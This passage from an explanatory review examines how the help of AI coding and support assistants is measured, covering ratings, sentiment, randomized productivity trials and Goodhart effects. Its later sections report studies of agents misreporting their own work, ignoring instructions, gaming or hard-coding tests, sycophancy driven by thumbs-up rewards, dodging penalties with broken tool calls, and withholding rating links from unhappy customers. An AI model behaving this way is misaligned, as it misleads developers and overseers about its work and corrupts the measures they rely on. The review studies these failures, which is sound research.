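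Ehsani and colleagues used SentiStrength-SE, a sentiment tool designed for software developers' writing, and reported neutral conversations separately. They also replaced code and error messages with placeholders before the analysis, so an error message could not make a conversation look angry.

The lack of a neutral category explains only part of the difference. Without the neutral conversations, 51% of those in the second study (108 of 211) are negative. For that share to reach 78%, the first study's method would have to classify most of the neutral conversations as negative.

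There is also direct evidence that this method was detecting something other than dissatisfaction. When Das and colleagues applied it to ChatGPT's own replies, it classified 61.4% of them as negative too. ChatGPT is rarely rude to its users and can't have been dissatisfied with its own help. More likely, the replies were classified as negative because conversations about software are full of words such as "error", "fail" and "wrong", whoever is writing.

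This also casts doubt on the study's comparison of tasks. Only 8% of the conversations about debugging were positive, compared with 47% of those about refactoring. ChatGPT may have been much worse at debugging, but the difference could also come from the topic. Developers who ask for help with a bug have to describe something broken, while a request to make working code more readable can be cheerful from the start. Comparing the first message of each conversation with the last would at least separate the topic from the developer's reaction to the help.

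The second study's tool gave more plausible results, but negative sentiment still did not indicate failure. It occurred in 16% of the conversations the researchers had labelled helpful and 15% of the unhelpful ones. Positive sentiment was a slightly better indicator, occurring in 18% of helpful conversations and 11% of unhelpful ones. Most developers wrote neutral requests whether or not the answers were good.

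PULSE offers a rare test of how well an outsider can infer satisfaction, because the real ratings were available for comparison. Chen and colleagues had three large language models predict each rating from the full record of the session. The correlations between predicted and real ratings ranged from 0.14 to 0.23. The models also tended to predict lower ratings than users gave, and OpenAI's o3 rarely predicted five stars. Even the researchers' own statistical model, whose inputs included whether the agent had pushed code, reached only 0.29. These figures suggest that most of what determines a rating isn't visible in the conversation, or that the ratings themselves are noisy. A researcher who infers satisfaction from text alone is likely to misjudge many individual developers.

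### Complaints during agent sessions

A complaint is more specific than a negative tone. A developer who writes "You changed the loading code after I told you not to" identifies what went wrong without using an angry word. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for such complaints in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. About 5,800 sessions came from the first release of SWE-chat, and the rest came from chat histories that developers had exported with the tool SpecStory.

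The researchers call each breakdown an episode, and count it only if the developer corrected the agent or otherwise pushed back. GPT-5.4 read whole sessions and flagged 29,896 possible episodes. A second pass removed nearly half of them, often because GPT-5.4 had flagged something that hadn't bothered the developer. Two human experts examined a sample of 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of the sample genuine.

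An episode can involve several problems at once. The most common were:

- The agent violated an explicit instruction (38%).
- It misread what the developer wanted (27%).
- It misreported its own work (23%).
- It wrote faulty code (18%).

Faulty code, which most benchmarks mainly test for, was only the fourth most common complaint. In 90.5% of the episodes, the damage was limited to the developer's effort and trust. Most of this damage would not appear in a project's records. If an agent fixes the invoice bug after the developer has told it three times to leave the loading code alone, the issue closes just as it would have after a smooth session.

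Misreported work matters most for anyone who relies on satisfaction ratings. Agents claimed that a feature worked, or that tests or a deployment had succeeded, and the developer then found that this was false. These are only the false reports that developers caught and complained about. A developer who believes a false report won't complain about it, and may even give the agent five stars.

Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't count an episode when a developer dislikes the agent's work but deletes it, fixes it by hand or closes the window without comment. They expect this to hide small coding mistakes in particular, because developers can easily correct those themselves. Ignored instructions are more likely to provoke a reply, so the ranking of complaints partly reflects which problems developers bother to mention.

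The same limitation affects the study's finding that 91% of the episodes with a visible resolution required the developer to push back. This figure doesn't show how often agents correct their own mistakes, because an episode enters the dataset only if the developer objected, which leaves out most mistakes that an agent noticed and corrected first. The figure also covers only the 9% of episodes that had a visible resolution.

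The number of complaints also depends heavily on how researchers define them. Baumann and colleagues reported pushback in 41% of turns in the first release of SWE-chat. Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 user turns among agents that run in a terminal, a group that includes those same sessions. Both figures may be right, because one episode can cover several turns and Tang and colleagues required stronger evidence. But a new agent's rate under one definition can't be meaningfully compared with an old agent's rate under the other.

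Comparisons over time are safer when the definition stays the same. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per turn fell, while the share involving ignored instructions or inaccurate reports grew. Those two problems did not necessarily become more frequent, since the total shrank. The shift suggests that agents improved more at diagnosing problems and writing code than at following instructions and reporting honestly, though changes in the mix of agents and users over the same period could explain some of it.

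Complaints also tend to recur within a project. After a session with an episode, the next session in the same repository also had an episode 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. An unsolved problem or a demanding developer could cause this. An agent with more critical users will get more complaints than an equally good agent with less critical users.

A benchmark can avoid differences in temperament by turning users' expectations into fixed requirements. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adds demands to existing coding tasks to suit a particular simulated user. For instance, a student needs an explanation of the fix, and an analyst has no permission to create database indexes. On 100 such tasks, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met all the original and added requirements in 48% of cases. The score is low partly because the researchers looked for tasks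 that another model, GPT-6 Luna, could solve in the original version but not with the added demands. They note that meeting stated expectations is only a proxy for satisfaction, which would need separate testing with people.

### How satisfaction compares with resolution

The table compares three kinds of evidence about the same piece of help.

| | Star rating | Sentiment or complaints | Issue resolution |
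|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds after the agent stops | During the conversation | Days to years |
| Coverage | About 5% of sessions in PULSE | Every recorded conversation, but only what the developer writes | Every issue in a tracker, but few with a recorded conversation |
| Cost | Little work for researchers, but it interrupts users | Cheap to compute, expensive to validate | Free records, but hard to link to an assistant |
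| Hidden defects | Missed unless the developer has already found them | Missed unless the developer mentions them | Some appear later as reopened issues or further fixes |

Speed is the clearest advantage of ratings. A company that changes its agent every few weeks can't wait months to learn whether issues stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues ran each of their comparisons for two to three weeks. But a rating is uninformed if the user gives it before trying the result.

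Data on issue resolution can be almost as sparse as user ratings. A tracker records the state of every issue, but researchers also need to know which conversation contributed to which outcome. In the OpenHands data that researchers used to calculate code survival, only about 6% of segments had a merge outcome, close to the 5% of sessions that received a rating on the same platform. The two measures probably miss different cases, because ratings over-represent talkative users and merge outcomes over-represent work that reached a pull request.

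Neither ratings nor issue resolution reliably detects a defect that nobody has noticed. Resolution does better if researchers keep tracking issues, because a customer who reports a wrong date in June can cause an issue from March to be reopened, while a five-star rating from March stays the same. Developers can also misjudge the benefits of an assistant, including how much time it saved them. An assistant trained to earn high ratings might learn to be convincing before it learns to be right.

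Satisfaction ratings are better at capturing difficulties in reaching a solution, such as repeated corrections and ignored instructions, and the value of help that left no code behind. This makes them useful alongside resolution, even where they are a poor substitute for it. For example, a conversation that resolved the issue but received two stars probably deserves a closer look. A five-star rating was probably given too early if the issue reopens a week later.

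Researchers could reduce that last problem by asking twice, as in the experiment with simulated users. Right after the agent stops, they would ask how easy it was to work with and whether it followed instructions. About a week later, when the developer in issue 412 would have had time to open the spreadsheet, they would ask whether the problem was gone.

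## Whether the assistant caused the resolution

Suppose the developer in issue 412 opens the spreadsheet a week later, sees the right date and confirms that the problem is gone. The issue is then resolved by almost any definition, but the assistant may not be the reason. Without the assistant, the developer might have found the extra time conversion an hour later, or worked it out from the Berlin user's comment.

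### The outcome nobody observes

The effect of help is the difference between what happened with the assistant and what would have happened without it. For a single issue *i*:

effect(*i*) = outcome with the assistant(*i*) − outcome without it(*i*)

If the outcome is 1 for a resolved issue and 0 for an unresolved one, the assistant's effect is 1 when the issue would not have been resolved without it and 0 when the outcome would have been the same. The effect is −1 when the assistant prevented a resolution, for example by leading the developer to repair a spreadsheet template that wasn't broken. The outcome can also be a quantity, such as the hours spent.

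A developer resolves an issue only once, either with an assistant or without one, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. Researchers call the missing outcome the counterfactual. They can't measure it for any single issue, so they compare a group of issues handled with an assistant to a group handled without one. This works only if the unassisted group's outcomes match what the assisted group's would have been without the assistant.

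In the following invented example, the assistant doesn't cause the resolution. A project has 200 issues, half easy and half hard, and its developers take 100 of them to an assistant.

| | Resolved with the assistant | Resolved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy issues | 64 of 80 (80%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Hard issues | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All issues | 70 of 100 (70%) | 49 of 100 (49%) |

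The assistant did worse than developers working without it on both easy and hard issues. Its overall resolution rate was still 21 percentage points higher, because developers mostly gave it the easy issues and kept the hard ones for themselves. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Difficulty is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both whether developers use the assistant and whether the issue gets resolved.

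Applying the unassisted rates to the issues that the assistant received corrects for this. Without help, the developers would have resolved 85% of the 80 easy issues and 40% of the 20 hard ones, or 68 + 8 = 76 in total. With help they resolved 70, so the assistant reduced the number of resolved issues by six.

The correction assumes that the hard issues in both groups were equally hard. If developers gave the assistant only the hardest of these, it may still have been useful. Issue trackers rarely record difficulty, let alone the developer's skill or how urgently somebody wanted a fix, so researchers using existing records can correct for only some confounders.

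### Which conversations researchers get to see

The studies of ChatGPT in issue threads cover only conversations that someone chose to publish. A developer may post a link because the answer worked, or because it was so wrong that colleagues would find it funny. Ordinary conversations probably get posted less often. Some links also stop working. Das and colleagues had to drop 177 of the 2,118 issues and pull requests they found because the conversation was no longer accessible. If people delete embarrassing conversations more often than useful ones, the remaining sample makes ChatGPT look more helpful than it was. But it is hard to tell whether the sample overstates or understates ChatGPT's helpfulness overall, and collecting more links of the same kind wouldn't help.

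Developers also choose which issues to take to a chatbot. Some ask about routine problems to save typing, while others ask only after failing on their own for an hour. Both habits affect the success rate even if the quality of the answers stays the same. Ehsani and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was more effective on simpler issues, but those are also easier for developers to resolve without ChatGPT, and the study included no issues that developers worked on without it for comparison.

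### Was GPT-4 worse than GPT-3.5?

Das and colleagues searched commits for ChatGPT's code and, surprisingly, found code from the older GPT-3.5 more often than code from GPT-4. GPT-3.5's code appeared in 39 of 220 issues (17.7%) and GPT-4's in 7 of 140 (5%). They suggest that developers may find GPT-3.5, which was free, more reliable.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 19 percentage points. But the developers chose their own models. Most people needed a paid subscription to use GPT-4 for much of that period, so its users may have differed from the other developers in their skills, projects and problems.

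Programming language alone could explain the gap in adoption between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Developers had adopted ChatGPT's code in 52% of the C++ issues, 20% of the JavaScript ones, 17% for C#, 9% for Python, 1% for TypeScript and none for Java. If the model made no difference within any language, but developers used GPT-3.5 for all the C++, JavaScript and C# issues and two thirds of the Python ones, and GPT-4 for the rest, the expected adoption rates would be about 18% for GPT-3.5 and 4% for GPT-4. That gap is slightly wider than the real one. This is an extreme case, because developers can't have divided the languages up so neatly, but the paper gives adoption by language and by model only separately, and those totals can't rule it out.

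The type of task may also explain the difference. Most cases of adoption involved refactoring. If people used GPT-3.5 to tidy code and GPT-4 to discuss designs, clone detection would find more adoption for GPT-3.5, however good GPT-4's advice was.

Some evidence suggests that people used the models differently. GPT-4 accounted for 634 of the 1,152 conversations (55%) but only 140 of the 360 issues with linked commits (39%). Comparing only issues with linked commits creates another problem, because an assistant can influence whether anyone makes a commit. If GPT-4 more often explained correctly that the software was working as intended, the comparison would leave out those successes. Dividing by all conversations instead makes GPT-4 look even worse, at 1% against 8%, but it also includes more conversations in which nobody wanted code.

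GPT-4 may still have been worse at these tasks, but the adoption rates are poor evidence for it. A fair comparison needs similar people to bring similar problems to both models. Chen and colleagues did this for satisfaction ratings by assigning versions of the agent at random.

### A coin flip for every issue

Random assignment also works for comparing development with and without AI. If a coin flip decides which issues a developer may use AI for, the two groups of issues will on average be equally difficult, urgent and well described, even if nobody has measured them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run for METR, which also had maintainers review AI-written patches.

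They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large and well known, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code. The trial worked as follows:

1. Each developer listed real issues from their own project and split up any that would take more than two hours.
2. For each issue, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI.
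3. A simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any tool, or none.
4. The developer did the work, submitted a pull request, made the changes that the reviewer asked for, and reported the time spent before and after the review.

The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They finished most issues in both groups, so the researchers compared how long the work took, rather than how many issues the developers resolved:

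change in time = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI − 1

The developers mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Allowing AI made the issues take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. If an issue would have taken 100 minutes without AI, it typically took 119 with AI, and the developer believed afterwards that it had taken 80. Experts' predictions were no better, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%. The developers were fairly good at forecasting which issues would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about how AI affected those times. This is a serious problem for anyone who measures help by asking developers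 how much time they saved.

The forecasts also improved the estimate. By chance, the issues with AI allowed were slightly harder, and a simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%. Because the developers had forecast the difficulty before the coin flip, the study could adjust for it, which reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%. The table of easy and hard issues uses the same kind of correction, but there is much less difference to correct when a coin flip has already roughly balanced the groups.

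Another strength is that developers defined the issues before knowing whether they could use AI. Some earlier studies counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, which can go up when AI writes longer code or developers split their work into smaller pieces. In this trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, so a researcher who counted lines would have concluded that AI made developers more productive.

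Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The researchers warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial at Google in which 96 engineers completed a set task about 21% faster with AI, though the confidence interval was wide. Both results can be right, because a developer who has known a project for five years has less to gain from a tool that explains it.

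The 19% slowdown is a historical result, since the tools date from February to June 2025. The gap between developers' beliefs and the actual effect may have outlasted the slowdown, but testing that would require another trial.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started that trial in August 2025, and by February 2026 no longer trusted the results. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. AI cut completion time by an estimated 18% for the original developers (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase), but both intervals include no effect.

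The main reason for doubt is that many developers had become unwilling to give up AI for half of their work. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the developers in METR's survey said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten issues. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take two hours each with AI and 20 hours each without. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will correctly find that AI makes no difference to those eight, but it will miss the 36 hours AI would save on the other two.

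The coin flip still protected internal validity for the tasks that developers submitted and finished, but the results were harder to generalize because those tasks no longer represented the rest. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. If they gave up on the longest of these, work without AI would look faster than it was, and AI would look too slow by comparison. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

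METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection worse, but its researchers think rising expectations of AI were the main cause. They believe the real speed-up was probably larger than the estimates and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. This judgement is reasonable, but it rests mostly on developers' own reports, which the first trial gave good reason to distrust.

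Researchers could address this problem by running shorter trials with higher pay, or by assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none, though both options have drawbacks. The second option prevents developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer people might agree to take part, and METR expects such a trial to be worse at detecting effects.

The newest approach is to give every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

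The pilot's participants had only one task, so they couldn't hold any back, and none of them had to work without AI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were never compared this way. But the pilot shows only how much better participants did with one model than with another on a single task, not how they would have done without either. The result also doesn't contradict Hua's finding that access to Fable 5 had no measurable effect on merged pull requests. Hua's users switched to the newer Opus 4.8, and a program can keep getting faster long after a pull request would have been merged.

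### Resolutions per hour in customer support

Experiments in customer support can measure speed, resolution and satisfaction together. Human agents provide technical support or shop service by chat, and an "issue" is a customer's problem rather than an entry in a software project's tracker. An agent may close dozens of issues in a day, so researchers can collect far more outcomes than they can from developers.

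*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant gradually. This let the researchers compare how performance changed among agents with and without the assistant. The comparison is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide, because it assumes that both groups' performance would otherwise have changed in the same way. Access to the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average.

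That measure combines two things:

issues resolved per hour = chats finished per hour × share of chats resolved

Suppose a support agent finishes 2.5 chats an hour and resolves 80% of them, or two an hour. A 15% increase to 2.3 resolutions an hour could come from finishing more chats, resolving a larger share of them, or both. According to *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the study found little average change in the resolution rate or in customer satisfaction. The gain therefore came mainly from finishing more chats an hour, which let the company serve more customers.

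The effect also differed between agents. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. This is consistent with the METR trial, where experts working on their own projects gained nothing, but the jobs are too different for one result to confirm the other.

Ni and colleagues ran a larger randomized trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, in January and February 2024. They studied 5,940 support agents with less than a year's experience. About half got an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. They counted a problem as unresolved if the customer came back with it within three days, which happened after 38% of chats.

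Agents with access identified problems 7.9% faster, and their average rating rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, but customers were just as likely to come back. Satisfaction rose without a matching rise in resolution, and because the trial was randomised, this can't be because the happier customers had easier problems. Only about 15% of chats received a rating, although the share was similar in both groups.

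The trial also shows why access must be distinguished from use. Agents used the suggestions in only about 22% of chats, and those with lower ratings before the trial used them more. Comparing users with non-users would therefore have made the assistant look worse than it was. Ni and colleagues instead calculated how large the effect of use must have been to produce the difference between the two randomly assigned groups. Their estimate is 0.184 points, about four times the effect of access. It assumes that access made no difference when agents ignored the suggestions. The METR trial similarly measured the effect of allowing AI rather than of using it, because developers didn't use AI in about 16% of the AI-allowed issues that the researchers checked on screen recordings.

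The best-rated fifth of Alibaba's agents did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell and more of their customers came back. They also spent longer away from each chat, which the researchers think disrupted a routine that worked well. A company that looked only at its average rating would have missed this decline.

### What the experiments leave out

#### Later maintenance

METR's developers reported their time up to the end of the review. If AI saved an hour on the invoice bug but the fix took two more hours to repair in June, the trial would record only the saving. The Alibaba trial had a three-day limit, which is reasonable for a refund but far too short for software.

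Researchers could return to a trial's issues months later and count how many changes had needed repair. Random assignment would make the comparison fairer than in existing follow-ups of merged pull requests, where people chose which work to give to an agent. But the trial would have to be much larger. If about 4.5% of changes needed a verified follow-up fix, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found for agents' pull requests, 246 issues would produce about 11 fixes, too few to compare two groups.

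#### Other people's time

The METR trial counted the developer's time but not the code reviewer's. A developer who uses an agent to produce twice as many pull requests may be passing the work on to a maintainer. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers with AI tools write much more code without releasing as much new software, and this shift of work may be part of the reason. Researchers would have to randomise whole teams or projects to measure such effects.

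Developers also carry what they learn from one issue to the next. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found evidence that an AI assistant helped customer support agents learn. If AI teaches a developer how a project handles time zones, the developer will resolve the next time zone issue faster even if it is randomly assigned to be done without AI, and the trial will underestimate the benefit.

#### Work that nobody would have done without AI

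A trial that starts from a fixed list of issues provides little information about work that people take on only because AI makes it quick. METR (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people would do without AI from the speed-up on tasks they choose once they have it. The increase in the value of their work should normally lie between these two speed-ups.

In METR's example, an engineer divides a working day between documents and pull requests. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request five. With AI, both take one hour, so the engineer writes many more pull requests. The increase in output per hour is then:

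- 67% for the old mix of tasks, which contained few pull requests;
- 200% for the new mix, half of which consists of pull requests that would have taken five hours each without AI;
- 124% in value, if documents and pull requests are worth most in combination.

These figures depend on METR's formula for value and on the engineer choosing tasks well. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work where the speed-up on new tasks greatly exceeds the gain in value. For example, a maintainer might have an agent fix 40 spelling mistakes in old error messages that nobody would otherwise have fixed. The tracker would show 40 more resolved issues, and the time saved compared with fixing them by hand would be large, but the project would hardly be better off.

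In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates were that AI made respondents three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. The survey can't show whether they were better informed or just more cautious.

Replacing the respondent with a language model doesn't solve the problem. In another exploratory study, METR (2026) had a model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x, which the author regards as a soft upper bound on the real gain. Even perfect estimates would cover only tasks that people had chosen to give to Claude Code.

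A project could better estimate the value of extra resolutions by having its maintainers rank the open issues by importance before anyone starts work. If the assistant mostly resolved issues near the bottom of the list, the maintainers would know it had saved them time on work they could have skipped.

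## What happens when the measure becomes a target

Most of the studies so far used these measures to observe assistants. Companies also use them to train models and manage products, and a measure that works for observation can fail once somebody tries to raise it. This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

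If a careful developer's patch for issue 412 passes the New York test, it has almost certainly fixed the invoice dates, because a careful developer wouldn't add five hours to every date. An agent that tries hundreds of changes until the test passes might do that, so a passing test is weaker evidence that the agent fixed the dates.

The pressure on a measure can come from:

- Selection: an assistant produces several answers and submits the one with the highest score. The model stays the same.
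- Training: a company adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.
- Product incentives: a company changes the product, such as its default settings or the tasks it accepts, to raise a number that it reports or rewards.

### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Suppose that 1% of an agent's attempts at a hard issue are correct and another 2% are faulty but pass the tests. If the agent makes one attempt, it has a 3% chance of passing and a 1% chance of being correct, so the pass rate overstates its success by two percentage points. If it keeps trying until a patch passes, it will almost always pass, but only a third of the patches it submits will be correct. The pass rate then overstates its success by about 67 points, although neither the model nor the tests have changed.

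For an easier issue, where 50% of attempts are correct and 2% are faulty but pass, 96% of the submitted patches would be correct. Repeated attempts are therefore most trustworthy on easier issues, where a single attempt is more likely to succeed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier findings that faulty code that passes unit tests limits the accuracy of repeated attempts, and that the best number of attempts is often small.

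A checker that makes random mistakes can harm selection more than training. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) used the same faulty checkers for both, with a small language model that solved school maths problems. When a checker gave the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time, choosing the best of 32 answers kept only 57% of the improvement possible with a perfect checker. Training kept 91% in one run and 106% in another, which amounts to no measurable loss. Random mistakes average out over many training examples, because correct answers still earn 0.9 points on average and incorrect ones 0.1. Selection picks a single answer, which may be a wrong one that the checker accepted.

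Training and selection both did badly when the checker looked only at the format of the answer. Training taught the model to use the right format 97% of the time but kept only 16–30% of the improvement in accuracy, and selection gained almost nothing. Faulty software tests are probably more like the format checker than the random checker. If no test covers Los Angeles, the patch that adds five hours will pass every time, and more training won't average out the mistake.

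### How often models pass tests without solving the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the task descriptions. The researchers told agents to follow the description, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions. On tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when the researchers changed one expected result, and 54% when they added a test that contradicted another. On shorter programming problems with one expected result changed, it passed only 2.9% of the time.

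These rates apply to tasks that models cannot solve honestly, which are presumably uncommon in ordinary work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could solve honestly but that also offered shortcuts. The models took shortcuts in between 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) of runs. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling rates like these, because they depend on the task and the software around the model.

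*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see the tests that checked each feature alone, but not the tests that combined several features. They passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how it searched for solutions. The gap tended to be larger for bigger programs.

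Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", though they found that deliberate exploits were rare. The usual problem was that features worked separately but not together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't in itself evidence of gaming. A developer who trusts the visible tests gets a broken program whether or not the tests were gamed.

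One of the rare exploits shows how selection can lead to a worse program. OpenAI's Codex had written a genuine compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another version stored the answers to the visible tests, so it passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The search program chose this version because it had the higher visible score.

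### What training adds

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, including shortcuts. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after such training. In every pair, the trained model exploited flaws in its task more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in others.

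Part of the increase may come from greater ability, since some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them. Thaman found an even larger difference between two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had much more reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9%. But the rest of their later training also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

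### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o rollback

User ratings can also become a bad target. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and the new version was clearly more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and each change had looked beneficial individually, so it doesn't establish that the ratings alone caused the problem.

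Ratings also helped the update pass review. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, and the results, which included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, were good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. A test based on approval was unlikely to reveal that training had made the model too agreeable. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

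A coding assistant could fail in the same way. If the developer in issue 412 suspects the spreadsheet template, the assistant could agree, offer a new template and get a thumbs-up before anyone opens the exported file.

### Training on developers' live responses

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on how developers respond to it in real work. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company collects responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model and checks that the new version isn't worse. It can release a new version every five hours. Composer learned to exploit the reward in two ways:

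- Broken tool calls: Composer has to send a valid request to a tool when it wants to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid requests. Composer learned to send broken requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor now includes them as negative examples.
- Unnecessary questions: part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to keep the rate of edits stable.

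Both tricks exploited cases that the score left out. Researchers who leave silent issue threads out of a success rate take a similar risk, but old threads, unlike a model in training, can't change in response to the formula. The questions were harder to deal with than the broken requests because asking is often the right response to a user's vague request.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get something done. In their view, each attempt to cheat is effectively a bug report that helps them improve the training. This argument works well for failures that users notice, but less well for hidden defects or when an agent wrongly reports success and the developer believes it.

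Cursor's results are encouraging but limited evidence that developers got more help. In a comparison with live users, the number of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. However, Cursor gives no confidence intervals, and these outcomes are close to the signals it trained on.

### Raising closure and merge rates without helping more

A company could raise its closure or merge rate without changing the model. The tactics in this table are inferred from how the measures work, not from documented practice.

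| Tactic | Why the rate would rise | What could happen to issue 412 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose easy issues | Fewer attempts fail | The agent leaves the date bug to a human and fixes a spelling mistake |
| Close doubtful issues | Each one counts as resolved | The agent proposes closing it because the user in Berlin can't reproduce the bug |
| Propose small patches | Maintainers have less to object to | The agent corrects the spreadsheet but leaves the PDF wrong |
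| Claim success early | Some developers close issues without checking | The spreadsheet still shows 2 March |

A company can raise its assistant's resolution rate substantially by choosing easy issues. Suppose an assistant resolves 80% of easy issues and 30% of hard ones. If 80 of its 100 issues are easy, its overall rate is 70%. If the company sends hard issues elsewhere so that 95 of the 100 are easy, the rate rises to 77.5%, even though the assistant is no better at either kind.

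Training can shift towards easy work without anybody intending it. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) examined the effect of requiring code to pass more tests before a model learns from it. Requiring two tests instead of one improved the model, but stricter filters made it worse and disproportionately removed difficult examples. Composer's tendency to put off risky edits resembles choosing easy issues even more closely.

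Merge rates should be harder to manipulate than closure rates, because someone has to accept the code. This protection is weaker when developers merge their own pull requests, as they usually did in Hua's sample. Small patches are often good practice because they are easier to review and undo, but they become a problem when the agent leaves out part of the fix or splits one fix into five pull requests to get five merges.

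An AI assistant could raise its average rating by asking only satisfied customers to rate it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested whether models would do this in a simulated customer service job. The model was supposed to send every customer a rating link, and the researchers checked whether it withheld the link more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones. This was one of eight settings, and every leading model they tested gamed most of them at least occasionally.

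### What the remedies cost

#### Held-out tests

In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests from agents reduced successful gaming to almost zero but also lowered performance on ordinary tasks. This is probably because agents, like developers, use failing tests to work out what is wrong. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored normal performance and prevented some of the gaming.

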